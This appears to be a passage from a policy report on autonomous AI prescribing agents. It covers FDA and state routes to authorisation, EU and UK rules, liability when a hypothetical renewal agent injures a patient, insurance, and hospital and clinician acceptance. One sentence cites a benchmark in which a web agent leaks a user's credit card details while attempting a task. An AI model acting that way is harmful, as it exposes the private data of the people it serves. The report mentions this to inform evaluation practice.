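Of the products the FDA has cleared, the closest to a prescribing agent is insulin software from UpDoc, one of the companies in the ADVOCATE programme. It talks to adults with type 2 diabetes by voice or text, records their blood sugar and tells them how much insulin to take. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc showed that its product was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin system already on the market, and supplied software documentation and usability studies with patients and clinicians. The summary's entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable".

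With UpDoc, a clinician sets each patient's insulin type, starting dose, maximum dose and blood sugar targets, and fixed rules calculate the dose within those limits. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes that requires the dosing logic to stay fixed. Innolitics observes that the agency cleared a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. This may be why the FDA's spokesperson did not count UpDoc as an authorised chatbot.

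An agent that independently decides whether apixaban is still safe has no obvious equivalent on the market. Its developer would probably need to use the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device, as the developer of the eye-screening system IDx-DR did, or seek full premarket approval, which is the most demanding route. According to LaRocco and colleagues, the FDA has not cleared any autonomous prescribing service.

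Devices without authorisation have one federal route, the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Under the pilot, the FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements while a company collects data on patients in a new Medicare payment programme. Companies may have to supply evidence that the device is adequately safe and could plausibly benefit patients, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorisation later. It plans to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four areas and chose the glucose-monitor maker Dexcom as the first.

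The blood-thinner agent would not qualify for the pilot, which is limited to devices that support clinician-supervised treatment and pose no potential for serious risk. Atrial fibrillation is also not among the eligible conditions.

### The bill to make AI a prescriber

Federal law requires a prescription from a "practitioner licensed by law" for most of the drugs on Doctronic's list. H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI count as such a practitioner. The bill requires both a state statute that allows the AI to prescribe the drug and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation, although LaRocco and colleagues summarise it as requiring authorisation by either the state or the FDA.

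The bill would therefore be stricter than Utah's arrangement, which has only the state's permission. But the bill sets no standard of evidence, so a product could in principle meet the federal requirement through the same equivalence route that UpDoc used without a clinical trial. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025. It has not become law and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

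### State waivers, licences and bans

Among the waivers discussed so far, AI has begun renewing patients' prescriptions only under Utah's. Other states also have legal means to waive rules for AI. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months with some state rules suspended. In its January announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce mentioned an Arizona scheme and said that Wyoming was preparing its own. By July, the Associated Press listed Texas and Wyoming among the states waiving rules for AI.

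A waiver can take effect quickly, and it lets officials set conditions for each product and decide how much evidence is enough. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* found limited evidence of how well the renewal system performed before its release.

Licensing would replace these individual agreements with general rules. Bills in Idaho (House Bill 945) and Iowa (HSB 766) would license AI systems to diagnose or prescribe without human supervision. PYMNTS reports that they would also require audits. Neither bill had become law by July. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, promotes a template for such laws. An auditor might follow patients or merely read the company's records, so a licence would not by itself guarantee better evidence than a waiver.

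Some states have moved in the opposite direction:

- Illinois passed a law in 2025 that forbids AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions by itself.
- Nevada passed a law in the same year against offering AI as a provider of mental health care.
- California has barred AI products since January 2026 from implying that a licensed professional is giving the care.
- Oregon forbids software to use the title of nurse.

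The California and Oregon laws restrict what a system may be called more than what it may do. But even without a specific ban, an agent that renews prescriptions would be illegal in most states, because their licensing laws allow only licensed people to prescribe.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has no equivalent of Utah's waiver for an autonomous prescriber. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An AI agent for blood thinners could well be in class III. An independent body must examine the manufacturer's clinical evidence before sale, and for class III devices that evidence normally includes a study with patients.

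These rules do not forbid autonomy. ChestLink, which reports on some normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, obtained a European class IIb certificate in 2022. But the certificate covers only the device, and each member state decides who may prescribe, as each US state does.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, automatic logs and human oversight. The Act requires a design that people can oversee effectively, and it mentions automation bias, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen the link between the Act and device law, so the duties that eventually apply to a renewal agent may be lighter.

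In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock, where companies and the regulator work out how to test products that existing rules handle badly. Unlike Utah's sandbox, it does not give a product permission to treat patients. British device rules date from 2002 and still let manufacturers certify some medical software themselves, though the MHRA intends to tighten this. A national commission set up in September 2025 is advising on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

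An autonomous renewal agent would also need a change in British medicines law, which lists the professions that may prescribe.

### What each route demands

| Route | Status in December 2026 | Evidence before release |
|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance by equivalence | Open to products similar to one already on the market | Proof of equivalence; often no clinical trial |
| FDA De Novo or premarket approval | Open, but no autonomous prescriber has been through it | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually with a clinical study |
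| FDA's TEMPO pilot | Open to supervised, lower-risk devices | Evidence of adequate safety and a plausible benefit |
| H.R. 238 | Not law | Whatever the FDA and the state each require |
| State waiver | In use in Utah; schemes in other states | Negotiated for each product |
| State licence | Bills in Idaho and Iowa | Audits |
| European Union | Device rules in force; AI Act duties to follow | Clinical evaluation, which an independent body checks for class IIa and above |
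| United Kingdom | Under reform; no route for an AI prescriber | Depends on the device class |

None of these routes sets a numerical limit on the rate of serious harm from a prescribing agent. The two FDA routes that usually require a clinical study are the most demanding in the US, but they are slow and expensive. A company that can get a state waiver has little commercial reason to choose them unless the FDA intervenes.

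### One injured patient

Suppose a clinic group runs the agent inside its own record system, and the 81-year-old woman asks for her apixaban. Her latest creatinine is 1.6, but the laboratory has renamed the test and the agent finds only the old result of 1.1. It asks whether she takes any new medicines, and she says no, forgetting the ibuprofen. The agent renews the full dose, and ten weeks later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

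To win a negligence case, she has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the expected standard and thereby caused her injury. The last part may be the hardest, because some patients bleed on the correct dose too. Courts usually ask whether the error more likely than not caused the harm. If R₁ is the risk of a bleed with the care she received and R₀ the risk with proper care, the chance that the error caused her bleed is roughly

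(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 in 100 such patients bleed when they take the full dose with ibuprofen, and 3 in 100 when they take the half dose with it. The chance that the wrong dose caused her bleed is (5 − 3) / 5, or 40%, which is too low to show that it probably did. If proper care would also have stopped the ibuprofen and lowered the risk to 2 in 100, the chance that poor care caused the bleed is 60%. Her lawyer would therefore argue that the agent should have asked about painkillers by name. Utah's proposed rules for blood thinners include that question, which would help show that a careful prescriber asks it.

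### The claim against a clinician

If no clinician saw the renewal, the woman has little basis to sue an individual doctor over it. She could, though, sue the doctor in charge of the programme for careless supervision, for instance if that doctor had ignored earlier alarms about missing kidney results.

Her claim is much stronger if a doctor signed the renewal. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in US malpractice law, in which doctors can be blamed for following harmful AI advice or for ignoring helpful advice. It arises because courts compare the doctor with a reasonably careful colleague after the harm has happened. If the agent recommends the full dose and the doctor agrees, the patient's lawyer asks why the doctor did not check the creatinine, and if the agent recommends half but the doctor keeps the full dose,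 the lawyer produces the log with the warning.

Even in the double bind, a doctor is liable only if the decision falls below the standard of care and causes harm. A doctor who checked the latest creatinine, followed the drug label and recorded the reason has a good defence, whatever the AI recommended. But doing this for every renewal would use up most of the time the agent was meant to save.

### The claim against the clinic

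A clinic is normally liable for its employees' negligence. This rule is hard to apply to an AI agent, which is not an employee or a legal person. The woman would more naturally argue that the clinic itself was careless in choosing, connecting or monitoring the agent.

In this case she has a good argument, because the clinic controlled the connection to the laboratory and could have tested it after the name changed. If the clinic's dashboard showed that the agent was using older and older creatinine results, she could argue that the clinic should have noticed. But the clinic would have a reasonable defence if the developer had promised to monitor the connection and had given the clinic no way to check it.

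In Utah there may be no clinic to sue, because patients go directly to Doctronic, which makes the AI, employs the doctors who review its work, and provides the service.

### The claim against the developer

The woman could sue the developer for negligence, which is easier to prove if the company knew of a fault and left it in place. The company may learn of a fault from outsiders. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that researchers found flaws in Doctronic's public chatbot and said the flaws persisted after they told the company. The Utah system has some safeguards separate from that chatbot.

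She could also claim under product liability law, which focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. To decide whether a design is defective, many US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. An obvious alternative here is a fixed rule that blocks any renewal of apixaban without a recent creatinine result.

The developer could argue in its defence that software is a service and not a product, a point on which US courts have disagreed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design. Makers of drugs and prescription devices can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass the information on. The developer could try the same defence, but it is weak for an agent that prescribes without a doctor.

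FDA approval can provide another defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's safety. The Court had found in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that clearance by equivalence generally does not. Premarket approval, the most demanding review, may therefore protect a developer from lawsuits and leave injured patients without compensation. A developer that never applies to the FDA does not have this protection.

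The company that supplied the underlying language model could also become a defendant. In its discussion paper, the FDA makes the manufacturer of the finished device responsible for evaluating it. The FDA also suggests a voluntary scheme in which model companies would file confidential information with the agency, but asks what would make the scheme useful when those companies have little incentive to disclose that information.

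### Terms that disclaim liability

Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm caused by its products, according to the Stanford Freeman Spogli Institute. Such a term does not necessarily defeat a claim. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient had waived the right to sue for negligence, because patients who need care have little power to refuse. Other states apply their own tests. An unenforceable term can still do harm if an injured patient believes it and decides not to seek legal advice.

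If a clinic's contract with a developer sets a low cap on the developer's liability, courts will often enforce it. The woman did not sign that contract, so she can still sue both, but the clinic may be unable to recover from the developer what it pays her.

European law gives patients more protection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and AI, and manufacturers cannot exclude their liability under the directive by contract. A court may also presume that a product is defective if the patient shows that a defect is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. British law forbids a business to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It is less clear whether software by itself counts as a product under the UK's 1987 product liability law, which the Law Commission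 is reviewing.

### Insurance

Doctronic has said that its malpractice insurance covers its AI. That insurance helps an injured patient only if the company is legally liable, because liability insurance pays what the insured party owes. If a disclaimer defeated the patient's claim, the insurer would owe her nothing either. A regulator that relies on the insurance should therefore require the company to stop disclaiming liability for injuries.

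Agents are also harder to insure than doctors, because one fault can injure many patients at once. In the earlier example, an agent had a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that harmed 1,000 patients. If each claim costs $300,000, claims average $3 million a year but total $300 million in a year when the fault occurs. A policy that pays at most $10 million a year would fully compensate about 33 of the 1,000 patients. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies, so a clinic cannot assume that its existing policy covers the agent.

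### Should liability follow autonomy?

Some legal scholars propose that liability depend on how much the system does alone. A doctor who makes the decision after receiving a suggestion would remain responsible for it. As the system takes over the decision, responsibility would pass to the organisations that built and released it.

There is a good case for making the developer and the clinic pay. The doctor never saw the woman's renewal and could not have prevented her injury, while the developer could have added the rule about creatinine and the clinic could have tested its laboratory connection. Liability gives them a reason to take these precautions. Most of the 136 prescribers whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed had similar instincts. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' groups have asked the FDA to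 make developers responsible for the safety and performance of their products, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The FDA could require more evidence and monitoring from developers, but malpractice claims would still mostly depend on state law.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that the proposal needs a clear boundary between assisting and acting alone, and that no such boundary exists in practice. They interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers, who disagreed about what "agentic" meant and described systems sold as autonomous that worked under near-total human oversight. A developer could exploit the unclear boundary by advertising autonomy to customers while keeping a doctor's nominal signature so that the doctor is blamed for any harm. A system can also move from one category to the other without any change to its software, as under Utah's plan.

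It is better to judge responsibility by what the clinician could realistically have checked than by the label. A doctor who has the full record and ten minutes to review it can reasonably answer for a prescription renewal, but a doctor who signs 60 renewals an hour from summaries that omit the creatinine cannot.

LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing responsibility by the kind of uncertainty. The clinician would answer for the final choice if a case was truly ambiguous and the agent escalated it, while the developer would answer if the agent acted on a kind of case outside its competence. This division is sensible for escalated cases, but it would not settle the woman's claim, because the agent's confidence came from an old result and the fault lay partly in the clinic's laboratory connection.

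An agent's autonomy is therefore more useful for deciding whom the patient can sue than who finally pays. When an agent acts without approval, the law could make the organisation that runs it compensate the patient first, and the patient would not have to prove which company made the mistake. The organisation could then recover a share from the developer, the laboratory or the model supplier, depending on what went wrong. To do so, it would need the agent's complete log and a contract that did not cap the developer's share at a trivial amount.

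## What hospitals, clinicians and patients need before they accept an agent

A licence and clear liability rules would allow a clinic to use the blood-thinner agent but would not require anyone to use it. The clinic would still have to connect the agent to its records and test it on site. Its clinicians would have to take the cases the agent hands over, and its patients would have to be willing to talk to the agent.

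### An interview study of 20 developers and users

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, interviewed 20 people in the US who develop medical AI, fit it into clinics or use it with patients. They held the interviews by video between August and December 2025. Each lasted 45 to 60 minutes, and the researchers sorted the transcripts by theme.

The interviewees disagreed about what "agentic" means. Developers mostly meant software that plans, breaks a problem into parts, remembers and uses tools. People closer to patients meant something narrower, such as automating a workflow with fixed steps. One policy fellow would not call most current systems agentic, because each is good at only one task. A professor of medicine called the word "kind of a buzzword" and joked that people promised agents would do in 2025 what language models had failed to do in 2024, and that "agentic systems"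 would do in 2026 what agents had failed to do.

Two companies bidding to sell a hospital a product can use the same word for very different things. A contract that lists every action the software may take without approval would avoid the problem.

Nearly all the interviewees said the systems they knew worked under constant human oversight, regardless of how they were marketed. A doctoral student who works on clinical AI described current systems as "0% autonomous". One AI assistant for programming electrodes implanted in the brain cut the clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. The head of a start-up wanted the same review for paperwork, because unreviewed histories in permanent records would eventually harm someone.

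The interviewees also did not agree on how to measure success. "We don't know what are the metrics that matter," the professor said. He had asked a group of agents working together which clinical trials a patient was eligible for, and they sometimes listed four and sometimes none. He also thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct a mistake, but not in an emergency room. The start-up has no standard test for this and asks a small group of physicians to try each change before release.

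Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, by several of the same researchers, which found that 83% of evaluations of AI agents assessed technical performance, 53% safety or governance, 30% human factors and only 5% behaviour over time. They also cite a benchmark for web agents that gives a score of zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting it. A hospital would want to know about that difference before buying an agent.

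The study is good evidence of the range of opinion but not of how common each view is. The researchers recruited some participants through others, and most worked at universities, research institutes or technology companies. The 20 participants included one nurse practitioner and no patients. Asking everyone to define "agentic" may also have exaggerated the disagreement, because several participants did not normally use the word.

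### Do autonomous clinical systems exist?

Besides reporting opinions, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI systems "do not exist in clinical healthcare settings". As worded, this is wrong. The eye-screening system IDx-DR and the X-ray system ChestLink can give results without a doctor reading the images, and an artificial pancreas adjusts a patient's insulin dose without anyone approving each change.

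The conclusion is much closer to the truth for agents built on language models, which most of the interviewees had in mind. Dinc and Ardic's *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* found in July 2026 that current applications mostly gather information and prepare work, while humans make the final decisions. Utah announced its renewal programme after the interviews ended, but the programme is not yet a clear counterexample because physicians were still approving every renewal in the published results.

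The FDA authorised IDx-DR even though it missed about 13% of the people with more than mild disease in its main trial. This weakens the start-up head's argument in the interviews that society has no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong act alone when the stakes are high. Regulators and clinics accepted IDx-DR because it did one job, its error rate was known from a trial, and many of the patients it tested would otherwise have had no examination. A renewal agent could meet the last condition fairly easily, but the other two are harder because its job is wider and nobody has yet measured its error rate in a trial with patients.

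### Split records and shared tasks

Xu, Ko and Kvedar cite a survey of 43 US health systems in which 77% named immature tools as a barrier to adopting AI and 40% named uncertainty about regulation.

Tools seem immature partly because a patient's information is rarely all in one place. An executive in the interview study said that software vendors' agents work well inside their own platforms, but clinical work seldom stays inside one platform. Older record systems may lack the software connections an agent needs, and Xu, Ko and Kvedar note that these systems are common in small practices and in safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients.

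Tasks also cross several people's jobs. A researcher in the interview study gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves a doctor, nurses and administrators passing forms to one another. Somebody has to verify the insurance, check that a suitable chair is available, schedule delivery around the patient's discharge and document it all in more than one system. An agent that fills in the order form automates the easiest part. If the insurer queries the order, a person who knows the patient still has to call, and the patient may wait just as long as before.

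Renewing a prescription is simpler, which is probably why it came first, but it too has a part that is easy to miss. In the prescriber survey described below, one respondent wrote that clinicians use refill requests to keep track of when a patient is due for a visit. If the agent handles the requests, the clinic loses that reminder unless the agent also books the visit or tells someone it is due.

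### Testing at each site

Because laboratory connections and patients differ, each clinic has to test the agent locally. There are no national figures on how many hospitals do this for agents, but there are some for predictive AI, such as software that estimates an inpatient's risk of deteriorating. ASTP, the US government's health technology office, analysed surveys of hospitals in 2023 and 2024. These are the shares among hospitals that used predictive AI:

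| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored or re-evaluated at least some models after introducing them | not asked | 79% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports similar figures for 2023, when 61% of hospitals that used predictive AI models tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias.

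The figures probably overstate how ready hospitals are for agents, though the trend is encouraging. About half of the hospitals did not answer the 2024 survey, and the rest reported on themselves. Of those, 15% did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias. Predictive models are also much easier to test than agents. A hospital can run a risk score on last year's patients and see who deteriorated. To test the renewal agent, the hospital would have to check the connection to the laboratory, the questions the agent asks, the actions it takes and whether somebody picks up the cases it escalates.

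### Who pays for the testing

A local test costs a small clinic almost as much as a large one. Suppose, with invented figures, that two physicians each spend ten minutes on each of 300 difficult cases. That takes 100 hours and costs $15,000 at $150 an hour. If the developer changes the model every three months and the clinic repeats the test each time, the cost is $60,000 a year. That is $1 per renewal for a group with 60,000 renewals a year, but $20 per renewal for a rural clinic with 3,000, which could easily be more than the agent saves.

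Supervising the agent's daily work costs more. *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), a report from an American Hospital Association meeting, describes ANNA, an AI assistant that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month for WellSpan Health, a system of nine hospitals. ANNA contacts patients about overdue care and monitors safety, with no clinician on the line. WellSpan says that a person reviews every interaction before ANNA moves towards more autonomy. At three minutes a call, reviewing 140,000 calls would take 7,000 hours a month, or the full-time work of about 44 people. Few hospitals could afford that for long, so they face pressure to review less or give up the agent.

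The organisation that pays to test an agent may not be the one that benefits. If the blood-thinner agent prevents a stroke, the patient gains most and the insurer saves the cost of treatment, but the clinic that tested the agent may save nothing. Developers could pay for the tests, but they would then be funding the evaluation of their own product. Clinics with the same record system would spend less if they shared most of the testing and each checked only its own connections.

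### Guidance and certification

The main US guidance for hospitals is Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from September 2025. The Joint Commission accredits hospitals, and CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is a membership group of health systems, companies and patient advocates. The guidance has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure
- privacy, and openness with patients about the use of AI
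- data security
- continuing checks on quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events to an outside body
- assessment of risk and bias
- training for staff

Some of the advice would help a clinic with a renewal agent. Before buying, a hospital should ask how the developer tested the tool and whether the developer will validate it on a representative sample of the hospital's patients. The contract should specify who monitors the tool afterwards. Tools that drive clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork, and an update may require an extra check.

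However, the guidance does not cover agents separately, and it sets no error rate at which a hospital should refuse or withdraw a tool. It also leaves reporting voluntary, on the grounds that compulsory reports could hold back innovation. A hospital that found a dangerous fault in the renewal agent could therefore follow the guidance without warning others.

In May 2026 CHAI (2026) added eight playbooks with more detailed controls, written with more than 150 people who lead AI work in healthcare. The playbooks include instructions for setting up a governance committee and a framework for assessing tools, according to Healthcare Dive. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification the following week. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced in July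 that it was the first health network to earn the certification.

The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains that the certification programme assesses an organisation's governance and does not evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate. A certified hospital should have somebody whose job is to ask for the renewal agent's test results, but those results could still be poor.

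### Who may refuse an agent, and who may stop it

A 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, AHA reports. CommonSpirit also dropped the supplier of its AI scribe because the company could not meet CommonSpirit's rules on patient data. Its chief information officer, Daniel Barchi, says a clinician will always stand between an AI tool and a patient when the tool diagnoses or acts. Under that policy, CommonSpirit could not use the renewal agent, however well it performed in trials.

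Stopping an agent that is already running is a different problem from refusing to buy it. A committee that meets once a month cannot help a nurse who notices on a Saturday that the agent is reading last year's kidney results. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a report from Duke University based on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, write that clear accountability for each tool "is often lacking in practice". They recommend that hospitals:

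- keep a searchable list of every clinical AI tool, with the person accountable for it
- decide in advance who makes the final decision on safety
- have a plan for pausing or retiring a tool in an emergency
- keep the team that oversees a tool separate, if possible, from the team that runs it

ASTP's survey found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one body or person accountable for evaluating it, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more faults than one, but if a committee, a department head, an executive and the IT staff are all accountable, each may assume that another will act. A hospital using an agent that prescribes should name one person on each shift who can switch it off.

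Joyce and colleagues also point out that patients and families are often the first to notice when care goes wrong, but may not know that an AI tool was involved. Even a patient who talks to the renewal agent doesn't know which creatinine result it read, so she could report a bleed but not its cause.

### What 136 prescribers would allow

Clinicians may not want an agent even if their hospital approves it. LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. Three quarters were physicians, and nearly all the others were nurse practitioners. Most (86%) already used AI at work.

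The survey asked clinicians whether they would support agents that prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. For low-risk refills, 23.5% were in favour if the patient had no complex medical problems and 14% if the patient did. For refills of high-risk drugs and for all new prescriptions, support was 5% or lower and opposition was above 83%. A blood thinner would presumably count as high-risk, so hardly any of these clinicians would accept the agent in the running example.

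The next questions were about a confidence threshold for escalation. About two thirds (67.4%) chose the answer "I would not permit AI agents to prescribe drugs without it". LaRocco and colleagues reasonably conclude that clinicians see such a mechanism as necessary. But they did not ask whether clinicians would accept an agent that had one, and this result does not show that they would, because someone who opposed all AI prescribing had no better answer to choose.

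Respondents also rated two agents against one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse for patient safety) to 5 (much better). The agent with well-calibrated confidence scored 3.71 on average, and the one with poorly calibrated confidence scored 2.06. They therefore considered unreliable escalation worse than none. That could be sensible, because a hospital may relax its other checks if it believes the agent will ask for help. But some respondents may have compared the two agents with each other instead of with the one that never escalates.

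There was little agreement on who should set the threshold. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, and no other single option won a majority.

Respondents then considered two reasons why an agent might be unsure, and chose what it should show the clinician who takes over:

| What the agent should show | Several drugs are defensible | Few similar patients in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The competing options, with its confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
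| The patient's clinical data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

The shift is large, but more than a third still wanted to see the agent's options for an unfamiliar patient, despite the risk of automation bias.

Finally, the survey described a serious drug reaction after an agent's prescription and asked respondents to rate five parties' responsibility from 0 to 5. In all four versions, they held the AI company, the regulator and the health system more responsible on average than the clinician and the patient. The gap was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician had agreed with the agent. Patients got the lowest ratings in every version, although they had consented to the agent. When the agent had acted alone, respondents held the company slightly more responsible if the agent had reported high confidence than if it had reported low confidence (a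 difference of 0.29 points).

Many of the written comments were about blame. One clinician would never want to use AI if clinicians were held responsible "at all" for its mistakes. Another thought whoever takes on the liability should be paid for it. Others worried that drug companies or politicians could influence what an agent prescribes.

The sample is a serious limitation. Most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think that people with negative views were probably more likely to answer. Only 13 respondents worked in family medicine or general practice, where much of the routine renewing happens. The 23.5% represents 32 people, so even if the sample were random, the true figure could be from about 16% to 31%. Respondents also gave their views without seeing how well any agent performs. Opposition to unsupervised new prescriptions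 is too large for these problems to explain, but support for low-risk refills could be quite different among family doctors.

### Would the safeguards remove the autonomy?

LaRocco and colleagues argue that an agent with calibrated escalation, clear reports of its uncertainty and a reviewable record of its reasons would resemble a closely supervised advisory tool more than an autonomous agent. In their view, an agent that meets the minimum conditions for safety would have little autonomy.

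This depends on how often the agent escalates. If Doctronic's system acted alone on every request it did not escalate in Utah, it would still make 72% of the decisions, and the patients in those cases would depend on it entirely.

LaRocco and colleagues also discuss an objection to their conditions, which is that medicine often does without explanations. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that patients do better, although nobody fully understands how the drugs work. By that standard, a good randomised trial of the renewal agent would matter more than an account of its reasons in each case. LaRocco and colleagues reply that once an agent has authority to prescribe, hospitals need some signal for each decision to know when the agent should act and who answers for a mistake. The two demands are compatible, because a trial shows whether patients do better on average, while the record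 of a single case helps a clinic find the fault when a patient is harmed.

### Patients' trust

Patients are more positive about AI than the prescribers were about agents, but they too want a doctor in charge. Busch and colleagues (JAMA Network Open, 2025) surveyed 13,806 hospital patients in 43 countries and found that 57.6% had a positive view of AI in healthcare. However, 72.9% preferred decisions led by a physician, and 70.2% preferred AI that can explain itself, even if this made it slightly less accurate.

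In the US, trust in the organisations that would run the AI is low. Nong and Platt, in the same journal and year, reported on a survey of 2,039 adults. About 66% had little trust that their health system would use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust that it would make sure an AI tool did not harm them. People who trusted the health system in general also trusted it more with AI, while knowing more about AI made no clear difference. Health systems may therefore build more trust by treating patients well than by explaining how the agent works.

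Both surveys date from 2023, and neither asked about an agent that renews prescriptions. The people Busch and colleagues surveyed were also already in a hospital. Someone who has waited six weeks for an appointment might answer differently if choosing between an agent today and a doctor next month.

Trust is also useful only if the agent deserves it. A physician in the interview study noted that developers can make users trust something that doesn't. With the renewal agent, patients who trust it too little could hide symptoms because they fear losing the prescription or don't know who will read their answers. Patients who trust it too much could assume it would have found any problem, and so ignore black stools after a renewal. A clinic could ask patients after a renewal what they think the agent checked, and correct any misunderstandings.

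### Loss of skill

Clinicians who hand routine work to an agent may get worse at doing it themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths, and looked only at examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

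That is a large drop for experienced doctors within a few months. But the study was observational. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors may have been busier. Measuring how much of the drop was loss of skill would take a randomised study.

When an autonomous agent handles routine cases, clinicians stop seeing them. Clinicians who handle only escalated renewals would get more practice with difficult decisions, but they would lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like, and trainees might never acquire it. The loss would matter most if the clinic had to halt the agent and return thousands of routine renewals to people who had not done one for a year.

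A clinic could prevent some of this by sending a random 5% of routine renewals to clinicians who do not see the agent's decision. This would keep the clinicians in practice and give the clinic an unbiased sample for checking the agent. It would also use a little of the staff time the agent saves, so a clinic would probably be tempted to drop the arrangement once the agent seemed reliable.

### Unequal performance across groups and languages

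An agent can be safe on average and still serve some patients badly. Joyce and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat bias as a risk to patient safety, because a model that underestimates risk in one group gives those patients fewer alerts and later care. They cite a well-known 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer and colleagues of a US algorithm that chose patients for extra help by predicting their future healthcare costs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated them healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

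Language models can recommend different care for patients whose medical facts are identical. Omar and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in social and demographic details such as race, income or housing. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and mental health assessments more often for some groups, including homeless patients. The study did not test agents, but an agent built on such a model could place orders that differ in the same way.

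Performance also varies with language. In *Better to Ask in English* (2024), Jin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered health questions less correctly and less consistently in Spanish, Chinese and Hindi than in English. Newer models are much better in all these languages, so the measured gap is out of date, but a clinic still has to check for one. An agent that speaks Vietnamese fluently may not recognise an everyday Vietnamese expression for black stools, and a reviewer who reads only the English translation would not notice.

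Checking an agent's safety in each patient group takes far more cases than checking its average safety. By the rule of three, evaluators need about 300 cases from a group, all without serious harm, to show that the group's rate of serious harm is below 1%. If 5% of a clinic's patients speak Vietnamese, a random sample would need about 6,000 patients to include 300 Vietnamese speakers. The only practical way to reach that number is to recruit Vietnamese speakers deliberately, and a small clinic may not have 300.

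### The case against keeping agents out

Refusing an agent can also harm patients. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5,000 patients with atrial fibrillation each go without apixaban for 30 days a year because nobody renews their prescriptions in time, and that the drug lowers the yearly chance of a stroke from 4% to 1.5%. Together they go about 410 patient-years without treatment each year, and have about ten more strokes than they would if they never ran out. Few hospital committees would count those strokes, because they were not caused by a product the hospital bought.

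Barchi makes a similar point at CommonSpirit. The dashboard that tracks the health system's 260 AI tools also shows 120, the number of people he says died in North American hospital car parks and garages in the previous year. The figure is meant as a reminder that healthcare is full of risks nobody thinks of as special. The comparison is weak because it doesn't show how many people an AI tool harms or helps. The stroke example is a better argument because it compares the same patients with and without the agent.

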